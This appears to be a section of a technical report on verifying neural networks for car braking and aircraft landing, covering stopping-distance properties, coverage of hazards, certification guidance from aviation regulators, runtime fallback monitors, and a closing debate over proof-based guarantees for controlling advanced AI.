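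Another approach is to leave the network unverified and check each action just before the car carries it out. If the action fails the condition, the system brakes fully instead. This takes very little computation and works for a network of any size. But a poor network could trigger emergency braking repeatedly, and a proof in advance shows whether it would ever do so. The two approaches also work together, as in the retrained cruise control network with its emergency brake for very small gaps.

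Cautious assumptions make the car safer but less useful. In the example with speeds of 30 and 10 m/s, allowing for a sudden stop by the car in front raises the required gap from 40 to 80 m, and allowing for a wet road as well raises it to 102 m, before any reaction time is included. In heavy traffic, other drivers would soon move into a gap that large, and each time the car would be outside its invariant again.

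## How much of a hazard such properties cover

Engineers who start from a safety proof know which crashes their property prevents. Most of the other properties in earlier sections come without such a proof, and a network can satisfy several of them at once and still be dangerous. Take an estimator that always outputs half the true stopping distance:

f(v, μ) = ½·[v·t + v²/(2μg)]

Suppose the network has to work at speeds up to 34 m/s and friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.7, with a reaction time of 1 s. Its distance estimate rises with speed and falls as friction increases, so a verifier would prove it monotone. The estimate also stays above v²/(2g), the shortest braking distance possible with a friction coefficient of 1. At 30 m/s on the dry road, for example, the estimate is 47.8 m and the lower bound is 45.9 m.

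A car that relies on this estimate and waits to brake until an obstacle is 47.8 m away will cover 30 m before the brakes act and hit the obstacle at 25.6 m/s.

### Why the verifier finds nothing wrong

A network that outputs half the true distance can still satisfy monotonicity, symmetry and rate-of-change properties, because none of them requires the output to be large enough. Half of a monotone function is still monotone. If the true distance is the same for every mass and heading, so is half of it. An upper limit on how fast the estimate can change becomes easier to satisfy, since half the distance changes half as fast.

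Some stronger properties expose the fault. "Turning a physical law into a property of a network" suggested requiring the estimate to increase with speed at a rate at least equal to the law's smallest slope. The half-distance estimator fails this requirement because its smallest slope is half the law's. But an estimator that is 20 m too low everywhere passes, because its slopes are the same as the law's.

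The energy balance exposes both estimators:

μg(d − v·t) = ½v²

The left side is the energy that friction absorbs per kilogram of car, and the right side is the car's kinetic energy per kilogram. At 30 m/s on the dry road, friction over the half-distance absorbs only 122 of the 450 J per kilogram, so the car would still have almost three quarters of its kinetic energy when it reached the obstacle. But this equation is the stopping distance formula rearranged, so it already contains the answer.

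### Stronger properties contain more of the model

The table compares four lower limits on the estimate at 30 m/s. The last two columns show how fast the car would hit an obstacle if the network output the lowest value allowed and the car began stopping at that distance from the obstacle.

| What the limit takes into account | Lowest estimate allowed | Impact speed, dry road | Impact speed, wet road |
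|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 30.0 m | 30.0 m/s | 30.0 m/s |
| Best possible grip | 45.9 m | 26.1 m/s | 27.8 m/s |
| Reaction time and best possible grip | 75.9 m | 16.4 m/s | 23.2 m/s |
| Reaction time and actual friction | 95.6 m dry, 144.8 m wet | 0 | 0 |

The third limit rejects the half-distance estimator but still allows serious crashes. Only the fourth limit, which is the complete formula, prevents them.

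Even when engineers need the whole reference model to write the property, a surrogate network is still useful because it is faster and needs less memory. The reference model can run for weeks on the ground, and the resulting proof applies to the small network used in flight.

Other networks do a job that nobody has a model for, such as recognising a new wildfire in an infrared image. Engineers can check these networks only against partial properties. The strongest guarantees are therefore available mainly for networks that replace something engineers already trust.

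This problem affects controllers less. The car-following condition in the previous section excludes unsafe accelerations but usually leaves a range of safe ones. The network still has to choose among them, for example to save fuel or keep the ride comfortable.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

An estimator can be exact only if it is monotone wherever the law is, so a counterexample proves that the estimator is wrong somewhere.

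Monotonicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The half-distance estimator is monotone but unsafe. An estimator that outputs 150 m below 25 m/s and 145 m at 25 m/s and above isn't monotone, but it is safe at speeds up to 30 m/s and friction of at least 0.4, because no car needs more than 144.8 m to stop under those conditions.

Such properties rule out only some of the ways a network can be wrong. A predicted pendulum that never moves can pass an energy check, and collision avoidance networks could satisfy all ten of their published properties and still cause collisions.

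A necessary condition can become useful for safety when engineers combine it with other evidence. The majoring points method, for example, combines monotonicity with a finite list of comparisons. Even ordinary testing would have shown that the half-distance estimator is wrong, since a single measured stop is enough.

### Other ways to run out of road

In the cases so far, the network's output was wrong, but a car or an aircraft can also overrun when the output is correct. *Coverage* is the share of a hazard's possible causes that a set of proved properties rules out. The table lists six causes of an overrun and marks which form of property rules out each.

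| Cause | Monotonicity | Symmetry | Conservation law | Output range | Never below the reference model | Rule from a vehicle safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong magnitude | Partly | No | Full balance only | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong friction input | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Sensor fault | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Law outside its range | No | No | No | No | No | No |
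| Late action | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Software error | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Suppose a perfect estimator receives a friction of 0.7 on a road where the true value is 0.4. It outputs 95.6 m, but the car needs 144.8 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 19.6 m/s. Every property of the network still holds, because each one concerns the input the network receives. The entries marked "partly" apply if the system always uses the lowest friction the road could plausibly have.

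A faulty speed sensor that shows 20 m/s when the car is doing 30 has a similar effect. Physics can help here as a check on the readings rather than on the network. With a friction coefficient of at most 1, braking on a level road can't reduce the speed by more than about 1 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a sudden drop from 30 to 20 must be a fault. A sensor that freezes at a constant value would pass this check.

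A proof based on a physical law doesn't cover situations outside the law's range. For example, a proof based on the ordinary braking formula doesn't apply to the aquaplaning car in "Where derivations go wrong".

If the estimate is right but braking starts half a second late, a car at 30 m/s needs another 15 m and hits the obstacle at 14.3 m/s. A rule from a vehicle safety proof prevents this if the controller causes the delay, but not if the brakes respond more slowly than the proof assumes.

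**Software error.** The code on board may differ from the network that the engineers verified, for example because someone converted the units incorrectly.

Converting the table into a percentage requires knowing how often each cause occurs. One property may be almost enough if wrong magnitudes cause nearly all overruns, but even a perfect proof about the network does little to prevent overruns if most of them begin with a wrong friction value.

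### Counting planted faults

Software engineers use *mutation testing* to measure how much a set of tests would miss. They make small changes to a program and count how many of the altered versions fail at least one test. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that the purpose is to evaluate the tests, not to find bugs in the program.

Researchers have planted faults in a neural network's training data (wrong labels, missing or noisy examples), in its training program (an extra or missing layer) and in the trained network (changed weights or deleted units). *DeepMutation* (2018) uses such faults to score the quality of test data. Nobody seems to have published a similar score for a set of physical properties.

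A small calculation gives an idea of what one would look like. Here are seven faults planted in an exact stopping-distance estimator, for speeds from 20 to 30 m/s and friction from 0.4 to 0.7:

| Planted fault | Monotonicity | Same answer for every mass | At least v²/(2g) | At least v·t + v²/(2g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true distance | – | – | – | Caught |
| 20 m too low | – | – | – | Caught |
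| Leaves out the reaction time | – | – | – | Caught |
| Treats m/s as km/h | – | – | Caught | Caught |
| Swaps wet and dry roads | Caught | – | – | – |
| 10% too low for a loaded car | – | Caught | – | – |
| Assumes every road is dry | – | – | – | – |

The first three properties catch three of the seven faults. Replacing the weaker limit with the stronger one raises this to six and requires only one more piece of information, the reaction time. The fault they still miss makes the estimate 49 m too short on the wet road at 30 m/s.

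Such a score depends heavily on the choice of faults. With ten different faults in how the estimator handles friction, the same properties could score much worse. A fair test would draw its faults from errors that real networks make in training and count only those that can lead to the hazard.

Another way to measure coverage is to check the properties against actual failures. The ten ACAS Xu properties covered none of the four collisions that Bak and Tran documented. The sample is tiny, and Bak and Tran had searched specifically for collisions, but the design they tested was realistic. *AutoSpec*'s high recall isn't comparable, because it counts data points instead of dangerous errors.

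### From a hazard to a requirement on the network

Aviation regulators instead start with the hazard. The main European guidance is EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* from March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, and its aim is to keep risk no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system.

Applicants first identify the hazards of the whole function and set safety objectives according to their severity. They then choose a system architecture, work out how the network could fail, and derive safety requirements, some of which fall on the network. For a runway overrun, the chain might look like this:

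1. *Hazard:* the aircraft runs off the end of the runway.
2. *System requirement:* the system warns the crew whenever the landing needs more runway than remains.
3. *Estimator requirement:* the estimate is never shorter than the distance the aircraft needs.
4. *Network property:* for every input in the operating domain, the output exceeds the reference model's by at least m metres.

The margin m allows for errors in the reference model. If comparisons with real landings suggest that the model's predictions can be 40 m too short, m must be at least 40 m. EASA asks applicants to record the reference model's accuracy for this reason, and notes that a surrogate for a physics-based model is "another step away from reality".

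Monotonicity doesn't appear in this chain, but it can help prove the fourth step, as it does with majoring points. An applicant who proved only monotonicity would have no argument that the aircraft stops in time.

Writing out the chain also shows that it assumes the friction value is right, the runway isn't flooded, and the brakes respond as expected. The network can't guarantee any of these, so each one needs a requirement on another part of the system. For software errors, EASA wants applicants to verify that converting the trained network into on-board code preserves its properties, and expects this to require specific techniques such as formal methods.

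The hardest step is probably translating assumptions about the whole system into evidence about the network, and regulators leave most of it to the applicant. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) want evidence that a learned component performs its intended function correctly, and separate evidence that it doesn't contribute to failures of the aircraft. Their recommendations include formal methods, traceability, and checks on how well the data and the network's input space cover the requirements. They don't say how much evidence is enough for a function of a given criticality.

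An applicant can also verify every requirement on the list and still not cover the whole hazard, for example because the list has no requirement about standing water.

### How far regulators accept proofs

EASA considers formal methods promising for showing that a network is robust, but says they are currently limited to local evaluations. The checks on bearings and wildfire images are local in this sense. The whole-domain analysis of the Airbus braking network is an exception, but that network is very small.

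Some safety assessments also require probabilities, and for these EASA wants a conservative estimate of how often the network will fail in each way. The share of the domain in which the Airbus network violates monotonicity is not such an estimate. Vidot's analysis is more useful for another step EASA suggests, finding the regions where a network's errors are large and restricting its use there.

For now, EASA excludes machine learning from the most critical aviation functions, where a proof would be most valuable. Aviation software and hardware have an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor, and level E is for items with no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept machine learning only at the levels below B.

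The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) has proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning (the trial-and-error training used for many controllers) and systems that operate without a person present. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August 2026. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking every applicant how the evidence for an AI system is linked to its safety assessment.

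### A shared standard for aircraft

Aircraft makers need approval on both sides of the Atlantic, so the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee was formed in 2019. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

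The first version will cover only levels C and D. According to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the committee hasn't agreed on guidance for A and B. The three authors work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft standard concentrates too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on evaluating the finished product. Proved properties could help address this concern because they are evidence about the finished network, regardless of how engineers trained it.

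Meanwhile, the FAA has been approving methods case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a Collins network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules. They chose this function because it is at level D and the pilot makes the decision, so a bad recommendation carries little risk.

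### Fallback functions

If a property fails in part of the domain, the network may still be usable with a backup. EASA describes using a monitor that checks the network's output and switches to a traditional system when something is wrong. Applicants can use this setup to compensate for gaps in the evidence about training or in the explanation of the network's behaviour, but not for an incomplete safety assessment.

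A simple fallback for stopping distance is the formula with friction fixed at 0.4. It gives 144.8 m at 30 m/s, which is safe on both the wet and the dry road but 49 m too long on the dry one. If the car used it all the time, drivers would get constant false warnings. Using it only in the small regions where a verifier has found violations would cause far fewer.

The monitor can compare each output with the same physical limits that a verifier uses. At 30 m/s it would reject the half-distance estimate of 47.8 m, because reaction time and braking with the best possible grip require at least 75.9 m. But it would miss the same errors as the property. For example, an estimator that treats every road as dry would never trigger the fallback.

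The backup also has to be independent of the network. EASA warns that duplicating a function improves reliability only if the two versions don't make the same errors. If both take their friction value from the same faulty source, both will be wrong at the same time.

The system also needs a monitor to detect inputs outside the operating domain. EASA expects monitoring to be relatively simple for a network with a few numerical inputs, but much harder for one that takes camera images. Even with a few inputs, the monitor can only check quantities that the aircraft measures. If nothing on the aircraft measures the depth of water on the runway, the monitor may be unable to distinguish a flooded runway from an ordinary wet one.

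### Physics-based guarantees for advanced AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend guarantees like these from vehicles to advanced AI in general. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argue that proof is the only reliable way to control AI far more capable than people, because even a superintelligent system can't do what mathematics or physics rules out. They propose hardware and software that operate only with a proof that they meet their safety requirements.

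In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write that such a guarantee needs a model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can check. The car-following example has all three on a small scale. Its model is the equations of motion, and its specification is that the cars never touch.

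Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no model of most of the harms people fear from advanced AI is accurate enough to support a proof. Engineers can calculate how a car brakes, but no equation predicts how a person will react to a manipulative message, or what an unfamiliar virus will do in the human body. Dickson adds that even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, which may be impossible to get.

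Dalrymple and colleagues think the model of the world needs only as much detail as the specification and the AI's task require, and that it can include uncertainty. An AI that controls a power grid, for example, might need only a model of the grid. Dickson accepts that formal verification is useful for things like software and chip designs.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can block a harm at a point that is easy to model. Suppose a manufacturer proves that its DNA synthesiser never produces a sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The proof doesn't require a model of disease, which supports the case for guarantees. But it covers only the sequences on the list, and deciding which ones belong there requires the knowledge of biology that Dickson says is missing.
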